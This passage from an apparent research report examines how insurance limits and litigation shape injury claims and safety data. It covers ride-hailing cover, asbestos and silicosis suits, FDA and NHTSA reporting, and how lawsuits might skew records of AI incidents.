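BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of AB 2293 on California Stakeholders* (2025) compares California with Illinois, which has similar accident statistics and a much lower limit. Lawyers were involved in nearly 85% of these claims in California and 45% in Illinois. Payments averaged more than $300,000 per litigated claim in California and $30,000 per claim in Illinois. Uber and Lyft commissioned the research from BRG, a consultancy, and supplied the data, though BRG says its authors had independent access to it.

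The gap in lawyers' involvement is to be expected if lawyers choose cases by how much they can collect. The gap in payments is less informative because it compares litigated claims in one state with what appears to be the average for all claims in the other. Medical prices and legal habits also differ between the two states. Most importantly, neither comparison counts claims per trip or per crash. The $1 million limit might bring in new claims, or it might only bring lawyers into claims that passengers would have made anyway. The latter would change the cost but not the number of incidents counted.

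Wazzan, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Economic Effects of NY Statute VTL Article 44-B*, made a similar case about New York, also for Uber and Lyft. According to BRG's summary, most ride-hailing claims on this cover outside New York City settled for less than $25,000 per person, a fiftieth of the limit. This weakens the companies' argument, because if high limits inflate claims, they seem to do so for only a minority of them.

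In PropertyCasualty360's *Uber's battle against legal system abuse* (2026), a company representative makes a stronger claim than the consultants, saying that the high limits make ride-hailing firms attractive targets for inflated claims. Uber has also sued people it accuses of exploiting the limits. Transport Topics' *Uber Alleges Fraud Scheme by NY Groups Faking Crash Injuries* describes a case against New York law firms and clinics that allegedly staged crashes and performed unnecessary surgery, including spinal fusions. In Claims Journal's *Uber Alleges Insurance Fraud Scheme in Florida* (2025), the company accuses five drivers of taking bribes to stage accidents. The Los Angeles case in Bloomberg Government's *Uber Alleges Inflated Injury Bills in LA Insurance Fraud Lawsuit* (2025) is the most relevant to policy limits, because Uber says the lawyers took advantage of the $1 million requirement.

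These are accusations by a company that wants lower limits, and a few alleged conspiracies can't show how common inflated claims are. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, has published an analysis that accepts Uber's concerns about fraud as plausible but questions what the company charges riders for insurance. Across 100 nearly identical trips, the insurance charge on the most expensive trip was more than 3.6 times that on the cheapest. The amount Uber collects for insurance is therefore a poor guide to how much injury claims cost it.

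Independent evidence is scarce because the companies hold most of the data. California's regulator requires them to report every trip and accident, but it released none of this data until 2021, after years of legal disputes, and what it releases is heavily redacted. The legislature's analysts noted that, as a result, regulators and independent researchers had published little.

California's SB 371 reduced the required cover in 2025, which gives researchers a better chance to test whether high limits attract claims. If crashes per million trips stay level while injury claims per crash fall, the old limit was probably attracting claims. Researchers would have to check whether claims had moved to other policies, such as the ride-hailing company's liability insurance. They would also need to find out whether the missing claims were inflated or came from badly injured people whose cases no longer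 paid enough for a lawyer. No independent figures on claims since the change seem to have appeared yet.

### Taxis and lorries

New York City requires for-hire drivers to carry at least $200,000 of personal injury cover, four times what ordinary motorists in the state need, according to Gizmodo's *Uber claims it's the victim of an elaborate fake car crash scheme*. A dishonest clinic could therefore bill far more for a taxi passenger than for someone hurt in a private car. American Transit, the state's largest taxi insurer, has accused medical providers of defrauding it of $450 million. It also reported net losses of about $700 million in 2024, which could reflect fraud, genuine injuries or premiums that were too low.

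Comparing injury claims per damage claim for taxis and private cars in the same city would be more informative than either sum. The comparison would need to adjust for the number of people in each vehicle, since a taxi with three passengers can produce four injury claims from one minor collision.

Lorries are harder to study this way. A loaded lorry does more harm to the people it hits than a car would, so its operator has good reason to buy a larger policy. Lorries with high limits could therefore have larger injury claims, and more of them per damage claim, even if no claimant asked about the insurance. A fair comparison would need lorries of similar weight, on similar roads, whose limits differ because of a rule their operators did not choose.

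## Evidence from product liability

In product liability, the law on harm from goods that companies make or sell, it is often harder to tell who was involved than it is after a car crash. A retired pipefitter with damaged lungs may have worked near dozens of companies' materials forty years earlier, and doctors may disagree about which disease he has. His lawyer therefore has some choice about which companies to blame and how to describe the injury. If money influences those choices, it can change the content of the claims on record as well as their number.

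### Asbestos after the bankruptcies

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral whose fibres can scar the lungs and cause several cancers, including mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The illness often takes about 40 years to appear. Millions of Americans worked around asbestos, and many manufacturers failed to warn or protect them.

In *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), Stephen Carroll and colleagues at RAND estimate that about 730,000 people had made claims by the end of 2002. At first, the main defendants were companies that made asbestos products. The largest, Johns Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Another 18 companies followed in the 1980s, 17 in the 1990s and 36 between 2000 and the middle of 2004. American law halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and its claimants often apply instead to a trust that pays a small fraction of the agreed value of their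 claims.

The lawyers responded by asking for more money from companies they had treated as peripheral and by looking for new companies to sue. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) also reported that lawyers named additional defendants as the original ones could no longer pay.

To count the defendants, RAND researchers merged lists from lawyers, insurers and courts into 10,463 names, some of them subsidiaries or misspellings. They checked a random sample of 500 and could identify 401, which implies about 8,400 separate defendants (10,463 × 401/500). These came from 75 of the 83 industries in the US government's classification, including hotels, food stores and film companies. RAND regards the early manufacturers' responsibility as indisputable, but thinks the responsibility of many later defendants is open to dispute. For example, a textile worker may well have breathed asbestos fibres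 from a machine's gaskets, but probably far fewer than a shipyard worker did.

The number of claimants rose too. Major defendants that received 10,000 to 20,000 claims a year in the early 1990s were receiving three to five times as many by 2000. The RAND researchers checked whether illness could explain this by comparing a 1982 forecast of mesothelioma cases with cancer registry data for five years between 1977 and 1997. The forecast was very close, so they attributed the unexpected claims mainly to factors that made people more likely to claim, such as greater awareness, the internet and lawyers' advertising. But the check covered only mesothelioma, a cancer, and by the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer. When the Manville trust had independent doctors review a random sample of claimants' X-rays, about half failed.

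Bankruptcy, like losing insurance, removes money that claimants could have collected. The spread to new defendants is therefore good evidence that claims move toward whoever can pay. The growth in claimants is weaker evidence, because rising claims also pushed companies into bankruptcy. The law encouraged early and numerous claims as well. Many states set deadlines that forced people to file before they felt ill, and a bankrupt company's reorganisation plan needed the support of 75% of current claimants, which gave law firms with many clients more power in the negotiations.

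### Garlock's gaskets

The bankruptcy of Garlock, which made asbestos gaskets (the seals between sections of pipe), shows how blame for the same illness can shift. Workers could breathe in fibres when they cut or scraped the gaskets, but they usually had to remove other companies' asbestos insulation first, in what they described as a snowstorm of dust. Hodges (2014), the federal bankruptcy judge in *In re Garlock Sealing Technologies, LLC*, concluded that Garlock bore a relatively small share of the responsibility for its claimants' mesothelioma.

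Garlock's main defence had always been to blame the insulation. That became harder after the remaining big insulation makers went bankrupt in the early 2000s, because evidence that plaintiffs had worked with those companies' products often "disappeared". Hodges found that some plaintiffs and their lawyers had withheld this evidence, and had waited until Garlock had paid before claiming from the bankrupt companies' trusts.

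The bankruptcy judge allowed Garlock to investigate 15 settled or tried cases fully. On average, the plaintiffs had disclosed exposure to the products of about two bankrupt companies and later filed claims with the trusts of about 19. In a Texas case that ended in a $1.35 million verdict, the plaintiff denied knowing the name of Babcock & Wilcox, an insulation company, although his lawyers had filed a claim with its trust the day before. In three trials where Garlock had obtained the trust claims in time, juries found for the company, and the jury in a fourth assigned it 2% of the liability.

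Garlock's opponents projected from its past settlements that it owed $1–1.3 billion to present and future mesothelioma claimants. Judge Hodges estimated the liability at $125 million because he thought withheld evidence and the cost of defending trials had inflated the settlements. A researcher who measured the harm from gaskets by settlements could therefore have overstated it by a factor of eight to ten.

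Hodges acknowledged that the 15 cases were not a random sample, and he did not rule on whether the lawyers had acted properly. Trusts also accept looser evidence than courts do, though he thought this couldn't explain the pattern. The wider accusation remains contested. *A Critique Of RAND's Three Reports On Asbestos Trusts And Asbestos Litigation* (Sackett, 2015), written for a law firm that represents claimants, disputes a later RAND finding that plaintiffs fail to identify bankrupt manufacturers. It also objects that asbestos defendants and their insurers provided most of the funding.

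### A silicosis epidemic in the courts

Breathing the dust of silica, the main ingredient of sand, causes a lung disease called silicosis. Plaintiffs filed about 40 silicosis claims in Mississippi courts in 2000, 76 in 2001 and 10,642 in 2002. They filed 20,479 in total from 2002 through 2004.

In her opinion in *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, the Texas federal judge Jack (2005) compared these claims with official death figures. US silicosis deaths had fallen from 1,157 in 1968 to 187 in 1999. A Michigan study had found 6.44 living patients for each one who died, so she estimated about 1,204 new cases a year nationwide (187 × 6.44). Mississippi's courts had received more than five times as many claims as the whole country would produce in three years at that rate. She called the surge in claims a "phantom epidemic" because health officials and the state's medical bodies had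 noticed nothing.

The comparison is not decisive, because a wave of lawsuits can include everyone who is already ill, even people who fell ill decades earlier. Death records may also omit mild cases.

The X-rays are more convincing. The 9,083 plaintiffs who submitted forms named about 8,000 doctors who had treated them, but only 12 doctors had made all the silicosis diagnoses. One of the 12 had already examined X-rays of 1,807 of the plaintiffs for asbestos lawsuits, and 99% of the time he had found only marks consistent with asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos. When he examined the same people's X-rays for the silica cases, he found signs of silicosis in every one. Jack concluded that the diagnoses "were manufactured for money". She had authority over only one case, with 100 plaintiffs, and sent most of the rest back to state courts. She also emphasised that some plaintiffs were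 truly ill, including a man about to have a lung transplant.

These diagnoses changed which disease people were said to have, as well as how many were said to have it. Jack did not examine the defendants' insurance, so the case doesn't establish why the lawyers turned to silica. The screening company that produced most of the diagnoses switched from asbestos to silica around 2001, just as the large asbestos defendants were going bankrupt. The lawyers may have been looking for companies that could still pay, but the timing could be a coincidence.

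The false diagnoses might easily have stayed hidden. Jack required every plaintiff to submit a form with diagnostic details early on, but defendants normally never see these details if a case settles before they are disclosed (RAND, 2009). Carroll, Dixon and colleagues (2009) warn in *The Abuse of Medical Diagnostic Practices in Mass Litigation* that courts might not uncover similar practices in future. If the defendants had settled quickly, a database of silicosis claims would have gained thousands of entries that nobody had reason to question.

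Asbestos claims then fell about as abruptly as silica claims had risen. Bates White, a consultancy that works for defendants, reports that claims for asbestos conditions other than cancer fell from 55,000 a year in 2000 and 2001 to about 1,700 in 2005. These conditions take decades to develop, so a change in illness can't plausibly explain a 97% fall in four years. In *What's New in Asbestos Litigation?*, Behrens (2009), who defends companies in such cases, attributes the fall to laws that required medical evidence of impairment, courts that put the sickest claimants first, fewer mass trials and the fallout from Jack's ruling.

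### Claims written to fit the cover

Insurance can also influence how lawyers describe a harm. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended. Suppose a man who owns $10,000 injures someone during a fight and causes $200,000 of harm. If the victim has an 80% chance of proving assault, her claim is worth $8,000 on average, because she can collect only what he owns. If she has a 25% chance of proving carelessness, which his home insurance would cover in full, her claim is worth $50,000 on average. Her lawyer therefore has a strong reason to argue that he was careless, even though that is harder to prove.

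A plaintiff may present the defendant's conduct as less blameworthy than it was so that the defendant's insurance will cover the claim. The legal scholar Ellen Pryor calls this "underlitigating" in *The Stories We Tell* (1997). Abraham and Sharkey estimate that liability insurance pays most damages for wrongful harm, so a claim that falls outside a policy often has little value.

Lawyers can also look for a different defendant. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a California suit that accused a man of sexual battery and his mother of negligently failing to supervise him in her home. Her home insurer refused to pay because of the exclusion for intentional acts. In 2010 the state's supreme court ruled that, given the wording of her policies, her son's acts did not cancel her own coverage. The mother may well have been negligent, but a researcher who classified cases by the claim that insurance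 might cover would record this one as negligent supervision rather than sexual battery.

Victims may not sue when lawyers can't find a careless act to blame. In *Domestic Violence Torts*, Wriggins argues that lack of insurance is a major reason why people rarely sue over domestic violence. She points out that the law treats intentional harm as worse than carelessness, yet in practice mostly compensates victims of carelessness. She proposes that compulsory motor policies include minimum cover for domestic violence. Carey lists other reasons why these suits are scarce, including reluctant judges and the old rule that spouses could not sue each other, so insurance is unlikely to explain all of it. Few people would take the small number of suits as evidence that domestic violence is rare.

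The same incentive could lead victims of deliberate AI misuse to claim that the product was faulty. Suppose a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to impersonate a woman's son, steals her savings and disappears, so she sues the tool's maker for negligent safeguards. Her complaint may be justified, but whether her loss is recorded as a crime or as an AI failure could depend on which defendant has money.

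### Cases where insurance hardly matters

Mass torts, in which thousands of people sue over the same product, are an important exception. For *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?*, Baker (2023) interviewed 48 people in the field, including 14 plaintiffs' lawyers. He writes that lawyers in ordinary injury cases choose defendants and frame claims to match the insurance. The mass-tort lawyers said they paid little attention to insurance unless a defendant was close to insolvency. One told him, "I'm looking at their balance sheet, not their insurance."

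According to these lawyers, most pharmaceutical companies had not bought commercial insurance for product claims for at least ten years. Mass-tort defendants that do have insurance typically pay settlements from their own funds and recover money from their insurers later. The lawyers also did not soften their accusations to keep a claim within a policy's coverage. One said he wanted dramatic complaints because press coverage brings in more plaintiffs.

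Baker found his interviewees through personal contacts, and lawyers may prefer to say that their cases are about the merits. Still, their account fits the earlier calculation, in which insurance made no difference to a suit against a millionaire.

### Priest's spiral

The evidence so far concerns how claimants respond to money. In 1987 George Priest, a law professor at Yale, proposed that liability law and insurance could also destabilise each other. In the mid-1980s many American businesses, towns and professionals saw the price of liability insurance rise sharply or could not buy it at all. Legislators in several states looked for the cause in injury law. Texas assigned the subject to a Joint Committee on Liability Insurance and Tort Law and Procedure, which presented *The Joint Committee Report to the 70th Legislature* (1987) to the governor that January.

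Priest's *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* explains the crisis roughly as follows.

Step 1: Courts made companies liable for more injuries, partly because they thought companies could insure themselves and spread the cost through their prices.

Step 2: Wider liability raised the expected cost of claims and increased the differences between companies that shared an insurance pool.

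Step 3: Premiums reflected the pool's average cost, so the safest companies found insurance a bad deal and left.

As companies dropped their insurance, the average cost of covering those that remained rose. Insurers raised premiums again and more companies left, until insurers stopped offering some types of cover.

In a hypothetical pool of five companies, each is willing to pay up to 30% more than its own expected claims, and the insurer charges them all the average of their expected claims.

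| | Expected claims of each company | Premium if all five stay | Who leaves | Final premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before liability widens | $40,000, $45,000, $50,000, $55,000, $60,000 | $50,000 | Nobody | $50,000 |
| After liability widens | $45,000, $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $140,000 | $85,000 | The three safest, one after another | $120,000 |

Expected claims rose 70% on average, but the premium rose 140% and three of the five companies lost their cover. Priest thought it ironic that courts had widened liability to give victims a kind of insurance but ended up reducing the insurance available.

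Judges may also be more willing to find a defendant liable if he is insured, which would start the process again. Parsons describes a British case from 1994 in which an 82-year-old man had shot and injured a young intruder who kept breaking into his garden shed. The judge awarded the intruder damages and, to calm public anger, pointed out that the old man was insured. Parsons wonders whether the judge would have been as willing to find him liable if he had been uninsured.

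The spiral could eventually limit itself, however. As companies drop their insurance, the smaller ones become less worth suing, so claims against them should fall even though their products are no safer. A researcher might then see premiums soar while claims against small companies fall.

### Was there an explosion of claims?

David Nye and Donald Gifford replied in 1988 with *The Myth of the Liability Insurance Claims Explosion: An Empirical Rebuttal*. If the number of claims had not exploded, it could not have caused the jump in premiums. This is a strong objection to politicians who blamed a flood of lawsuits, but a weaker one to Priest, whose mechanism requires only that claims become more costly, less predictable or more unequal between companies. Danzon's figures show that the number of claims had risen, at least in medicine.

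Priest's account had no data of its own. Baker counts him among the scholars who commented for years on the friction between product liability and its insurance without doing empirical research.

The insurance pricing cycle is a rival explanation that requires no change in law or claims. Liability insurers invest premiums for years before they pay claims. An insurer that expects to pay $1,000 in five years needs $519 now if it can earn 14% a year, roughly what five-year US government bonds paid in 1981. It needs $713 if it can earn 7%, roughly the rate in 1986. That fall in interest rates alone would raise the necessary premium by 37%. Competition can make the jump larger, because insurers that have undercut one another for years may all raise prices when their losses become obvious.

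The cycle explains a sudden, general rise in prices better than Priest's account does, since courts had been widening liability for decades. It explains less well why insurers refused some customers at any price. Parsons reports that huge losses on liability insurance, mainly from American business, helped bring the insurance market Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the late 1980s. Either explanation could account for those losses, because an insurer can lose money by charging too little or when courts make it pay for harms nobody expected it to cover.

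Other critics objected to the lesson policymakers drew. Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, argues that economists exaggerate how much insurance changes behaviour and underestimate its benefits, and that their theory became the main intellectual justification for efforts to cut back product liability. Even if Priest was right about premiums, cutting back liability would have left some injured people without compensation.

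### The richest company in the chain

Several companies make a chatbot, as several made a ship's pipework. Suppose an online pharmacy buys a chatbot from a small vendor, which builds it on a large laboratory's model. A customer asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the chatbot says yes because the vendor never updated the drug leaflets it uses. She falls ill. The vendor has no money and no insurance that covers AI, so her lawyer argues that the laboratory's model should have recognised the danger.

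Suppose 40 such injuries lead to claims. The vendor's leaflets caused 24, the pharmacy's settings caused 10 and the model itself caused 6.

| Main defendant | Vendor has no insurance | Vendor is fully insured |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 0 | 24 |
| Pharmacy | 10 | 10 |
| Laboratory | 30 | 6 |

Counting failures by defendant would make the model look 80% safer, when the only change was that the vendor had bought liability insurance. The example assumes that lawyers always sue the laboratory when the vendor can't pay, but some would sue the pharmacy instead. If they treated the illness as an ordinary pharmacy error, the record might not mention the chatbot.

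*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* (2025) also predicts that claims will move up the supply chain to large computing providers as well as model developers. According to the memo, this could help victims get compensated and lead to more cases against the companies that hold the evidence, but it could also draw in companies with only a remote connection to the harm.

Courts might stop asking which company was responsible. The memo suggests that they could follow the cases over DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. Many companies had made it, and the daughters usually couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Some courts therefore divided the damages among the manufacturers by market share. In New York, a company had to pay its share even if it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in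 question. If courts did the same for AI, the payments for a failure would show which companies had sold the most.

A laboratory might have one advantage over Garlock. If it kept the text the vendor's software sent to the model, it could show that the outdated leaflet came from the vendor, even if the vendor had gone bankrupt and deleted its files.

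## How lawsuits and claims shape incident data

Extra or redirected claims distort estimates of AI failure rates only if they reach incident data. Researchers have hardly studied how many AI claims do, but have studied the same question closely for medicines and medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected harm in two large databases, FAERS for drugs and MAUDE for medical devices. Manufacturers must report the harms they hear about, while patients, doctors and lawyers can choose to. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) cites estimates from the early 2000s that only 1% to 10% of adverse drug events are reported to the FDA.

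When few harms are reported, publicity can greatly change the count. If a wave of lawsuits raises the share of a drug's injuries reported to the FDA from 2% to 6%, the drug looks three times as dangerous, even if every report is true. This is called stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or litigation rather than by more harm.

A lawsuit can lead to an incident report in two ways. The plaintiff's lawyer may file one, or the manufacturer may learn of the injury from the court papers and have to report it, within 15 days for a drug and 30 days for a device. Guidehouse, a consultancy, has seen manufacturers give up on sorting these cases and report every plaintiff, including duplicates and people with no injury. It advises against this because the extra reports could distort the safety data. A manufacturer still has to report if it wins the case, so a failed suit can leave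 a permanent entry.

### The surge in pelvic mesh reports

Surgeons implant synthetic mesh to treat incontinence and prolapse. In 2011 the FDA warned the public about complications, and thousands of women sued the manufacturers. *Lessons Learned from the MAUDE Database on Transvaginal Synthetic Mesh* (Abraham, Tzartzeva and colleagues, 2017) counted 1,687 reports in 2011, 11,710 in 2012, 43,680 in 2013 and 5,467 in 2014. Changes in the number of injuries can't plausibly explain a 26-fold rise in two years followed by an 87% fall in the next.

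Reports from lawyers increased 18.6-fold in 2012 and rose again in 2013. But reports from physicians also tripled in 2012 and increased another 5.6-fold in 2013, or about 17-fold over the two years. Abraham and colleagues link the surge to the FDA's warning. Their figures aren't enough to separate the effect of the warning from that of the lawsuits, and more than half of the 2013 reports don't give the filer's occupation.

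Reviewers who later read 900 mesh reports in depth found that manufacturers had filed 46%, lawyers 41%, health care providers 10% and patients 2%. The lawyers' share probably understates the influence of litigation, because a manufacturer's report may also have started with a lawsuit. The same reviewers found only about 40,000 mesh reports from 2000 to 2017, fewer than Abraham and colleagues counted for 2013 alone. The two teams probably searched the database or handled duplicates differently, so the measured size of a surge depends on the counting method.

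### Lawyers' advertisements

American law firms spend about $114 million a year on television advertisements to find people injured by a drug or device. Drug makers often argue in court that these advertisements inflate the number of injury reports. In one case over the drug Neurontin, an expert witness shaded four years of a graph and labelled them "publicity bias" without showing how much publicity there had been.

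Tippett and Chen tested the idea with 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs and 53,765 broadcasts of advertisements between June 2015 and June 2016. They found no significant relationship between the advertisements and the reports. Their estimates imply about 19% more reports in the week after an FDA safety action and about 9% more in the week after media coverage. Lawyers filed 6% of the reports on average, largely because they filed 68% of those on testosterone. The median for a drug group was 0.6%.

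Tippett and Chen's study is good evidence that people don't write to the FDA soon after seeing an advertisement, but weaker evidence against a slower effect. It looked for changes up to four weeks later, whereas a law firm may take months to sign up clients and check their records. The testosterone reports arrived in bursts many weeks after the advertising peaked. The study also covered a single year and left out local television and the internet.

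The effect of official warnings on reporting is also uncertain. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, a 2019 conference abstract, compared reports on 31 drugs before and after FDA alerts and found no significant difference overall, although a few alerts had a strong and immediate impact. Stimulated reporting seems concentrated in a few products, so a study that averages over many drugs can easily miss it.

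### An HIV drug and bone damage

Lawsuits can greatly distort the incident data for a single product. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched 20.7 million FAERS reports for osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Lawyers had filed 25.8% of the reports on this condition, compared with 2.6% of all reports in the database. Most of the lawyers' osteonecrosis reports concerned tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug whose maker faces mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney injuries.

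Researchers can't calculate an injury rate from FAERS because nobody records how many people took each drug. They use substitutes such as the reporting odds ratio, which compares how often reports on one drug mention a condition with how often reports on other drugs do. If 20 reports on a drug mention the condition for every 1,000 that don't, and the figure for other drugs is one per 1,000, the ratio is 20.

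For tenofovir disoproxil and osteonecrosis, the ratio was 157.9. When Qi and colleagues counted only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.33. It was 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, where lawyers file very few reports on this condition. However, the Canadian figure is based on only three cases and the Japanese one on 18. Even these lower ratios may overstate the drug's effect because HIV itself raises the risk of osteonecrosis. Among Japanese reports on patients with HIV, the ratio was 2.75.

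Leaving out lawyers' reports does not solve the problem. Lawyers filed 5,937 of the 7,027 reports on the drug and this condition, and health professionals filed 148. The other 942 came from consumers and people of unknown occupation, some of whom were probably law firms' clients. Leaving out lawyers' reports removed one of the 47 alarms linking drugs to this condition, whereas counting only health professionals' reports removed 12.

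Professionals, though, may not report harms that matter more to patients than to doctors. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* examines hair loss from cancer drugs, including docetaxel, which is the subject of American lawsuits over permanent hair loss. Docetaxel's reporting ratio falls sharply when only professionals' reports are counted. Litigation may have inflated the higher figure, but the lower figure may be too low if doctors treating cancer think hair loss is too minor to report.

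### Lawsuits can also hide harms

Extra reports of one harm can make another harder to see. Suppose 50 of a drug's 1,000 reports, or 5%, concern kidney failure, compared with 2% for other drugs. Lawyers then submit 4,000 reports about a movement disorder. The 50 kidney failure reports now make up 1% of the drug's total, so kidney failure no longer stands out as a possible side effect.

*FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) summarizes an analysis by two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan. They studied how reports linked to litigation affect statistical warnings in the FDA's adverse event database (FAERS), using data up to the end of 2018. They identified 209,198 warnings by analyzing the data both with and without those reports. About 90% of the warnings appeared either way, but about 4% appeared only after they removed the litigation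 reports, most often for kidney disease. For the stomach drug metoclopramide, 65% of 27,918 reports were linked to litigation.

Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting*, had more reassuring results. They studied two drugs whose makers faced lawsuits and found that lawyers' reports did not hide well-established harms that the suits were not about. For atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, lawyers' reports lowered a measure of its link with muscle breakdown from 18.0 to 15.4, still a very strong warning. For the acne drug isotretinoin, they raised the measure for birth defects in some years and lowered it in others, but it always stayed above the threshold for a warning.

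The two results are compatible because strong, well-known warnings can still be detected when lawyers file many reports, while some weak ones cannot. For AI, a database affected by lawsuits could therefore still help identify kinds of failure, even if its counts are a poor measure of how often they happen.

The timing of reports can also mislead. *Gynecological malignancy signal triage* found a sharp peak in 2021 in reports linking drugs to cancers of the cervix, ovary and uterus. Most of the peak came from ranitidine, a heartburn drug, and lawyers had filed a substantial fraction of the ranitidine reports. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, the drug was withdrawn from sale in 2020 because laboratory tests found an impurity. The peak came after the danger was known and people had largely stopped taking the drug, although some of the reports may reflect earlier use because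 cancer takes years to develop.

### Claims against carmakers

American law connects claims to safety data more directly for cars. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), makers of light vehicles must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) each death or injury in the United States identified in a claim against them, if the vehicle is less than ten years old. They must also report deaths and injuries that a notice to them blames on a possible defect. A 2025 Federal Register notice confirms that carmakers must still report such claims, and NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* lists the deadlines for 2026. Carmakers also submit quarterly counts of property-damage claims and consumer complaints.

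A claim enters this data before anyone has shown that the car was defective. Insurance could therefore affect the data by changing whom lawyers sue, since a lawyer has more reason to blame the manufacturer's brakes when the driver is uninsured. Small manufacturers, including those that make fewer than 5,000 light vehicles a year, have to report claims over deaths but not over injuries. An accident that injures someone may therefore be recorded if a large company made the car but not if a small one did.

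NHTSA also collects complaints from drivers. According to its 2011 report on Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, it usually received 30,000 to 40,000 a year. It received more than 50,000 in the first nine months of 2010, after Toyota had recalled millions of cars and Congress had taken up the issue.

An earlier episode shows more clearly that publicity can produce complaints. In March 2004 NHTSA began investigating whether Toyota's electronic throttle was causing sudden acceleration. The press covered the investigation widely, and complaints rose significantly, including for models without an electronic throttle. Investigators found no physical evidence of a fault in the throttle and closed the case that July. People petitioned the agency to look again in 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2009. All four petitions cited the high number of complaints, which publicity from the first investigation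 had helped to produce, as evidence of a defect.

Some of Toyota's cars had dangerous defects, but the number of complaints was a poor guide to them. Investigators learned more from what the drivers described. In 2007, NHTSA opened an investigation based on only five complaints, which described cars that kept accelerating at high speed after the driver had released the pedal. Loose floor mats were trapping the pedals, and Toyota recalled the mats. When Toyota later recalled 2.3 million cars because their pedals could stick, NHTSA could identify only one complaint that it believed involved that fault.

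### Where records of AI failures come from

AI has no equivalent of FAERS, a single database in which one regulator collects reports on every product. Records come from three public collections, mandatory reports, the courts and insurers. The public collections are the AI Incident Database, which is a crowdsourced list of failures and harms, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. A NHTSA order on crashes, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require reports.

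| Record | Who reports | What triggers a record | Is a claim needed? | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors checking | A public report, usually in the press | No | Researchers, the MIT tracker |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | A news article | No | Policymakers, companies |
| MIT tracker | Researchers who classify existing entries | An entry in the AI Incident Database | No | Researchers, journalists |
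| NHTSA crash order | Carmakers and operators | A crash with automated driving or driver assistance in use | No, but a claim may alert the company | NHTSA, researchers |
| EU AI Act | AI developers | A serious incident | No | EU and national regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A critical safety incident | No | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | A serious safety incident | No | State financial regulator |
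| Court dockets | People who sue | A lawsuit | Yes | Lawyers, researchers, insurers |
| Insurers' files | Policyholders and claimants | A claim, or notice that one may follow | Usually | The insurer |

Most of these sources can record an incident even if no one files a claim. But claims can influence the three public collections, because lawsuits get news coverage.

### Incidents that journalists know about

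According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC all gather incidents from publicly available news. The MIT tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, so an increase in both is only one piece of evidence. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), requires that the event "becomes public". Faults that a company finds and quietly repairs do not appear in these collections.

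These lists strongly influence how people understand AI risk. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* cites one research team that used 321 publicly reported incidents to classify the ways AI threatens privacy, and another that used 283 to classify AI system failures. Both uses are reasonable, since a classification requires examples of each kind of failure but not data on how common each one is. An increase in entries is harder to interpret. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) reports, from the MIT tracker, that incidents of harm are increasing, but people also used AI far more during those years, and journalists wrote about it more.

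OECD's *AI-Driven Insurance Claim Denials Lead to Harm and Lawsuits in the US* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor, shows how lawsuits can lead to a recorded incident. The entry draws on news coverage of health and property insurers that use AI to reject claims. Its AI-generated summary mentions wrongful denials, deaths and lawsuits, including one against UnitedHealth Group. Journalists might not have covered the denials without the lawsuits, so litigation probably made the entry more likely. The incident count still understates the harm, because this single entry covers a practice that may have affected thousands of patients.

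Nobody seems to have published the share of entries in these collections that began with a lawsuit or a demand for compensation. A researcher could estimate it by reading the articles linked to a random sample of entries. Without that figure, no one can tell how much a change in how often people file claims would alter the number of recorded incidents.

### Duties to report

Legally required reports do not depend on a journalist's interest or a victim's chance of compensation. NHTSA's 2021 crash order, which the agency relaxed in 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Operators of driverless taxis usually know at once when one of their vehicles crashes, but a company that sold a car with driver assistance years ago may not. The order counts press reports, claims and lawsuits as ways a company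 can learn of a crash, so litigation can add records for privately owned cars that it would not add for a closely monitored fleet.

The EU AI Act creates two duties to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's original timetable, a separate duty would apply from August 2026 to developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, so the second duty would cover few systems in the meantime.

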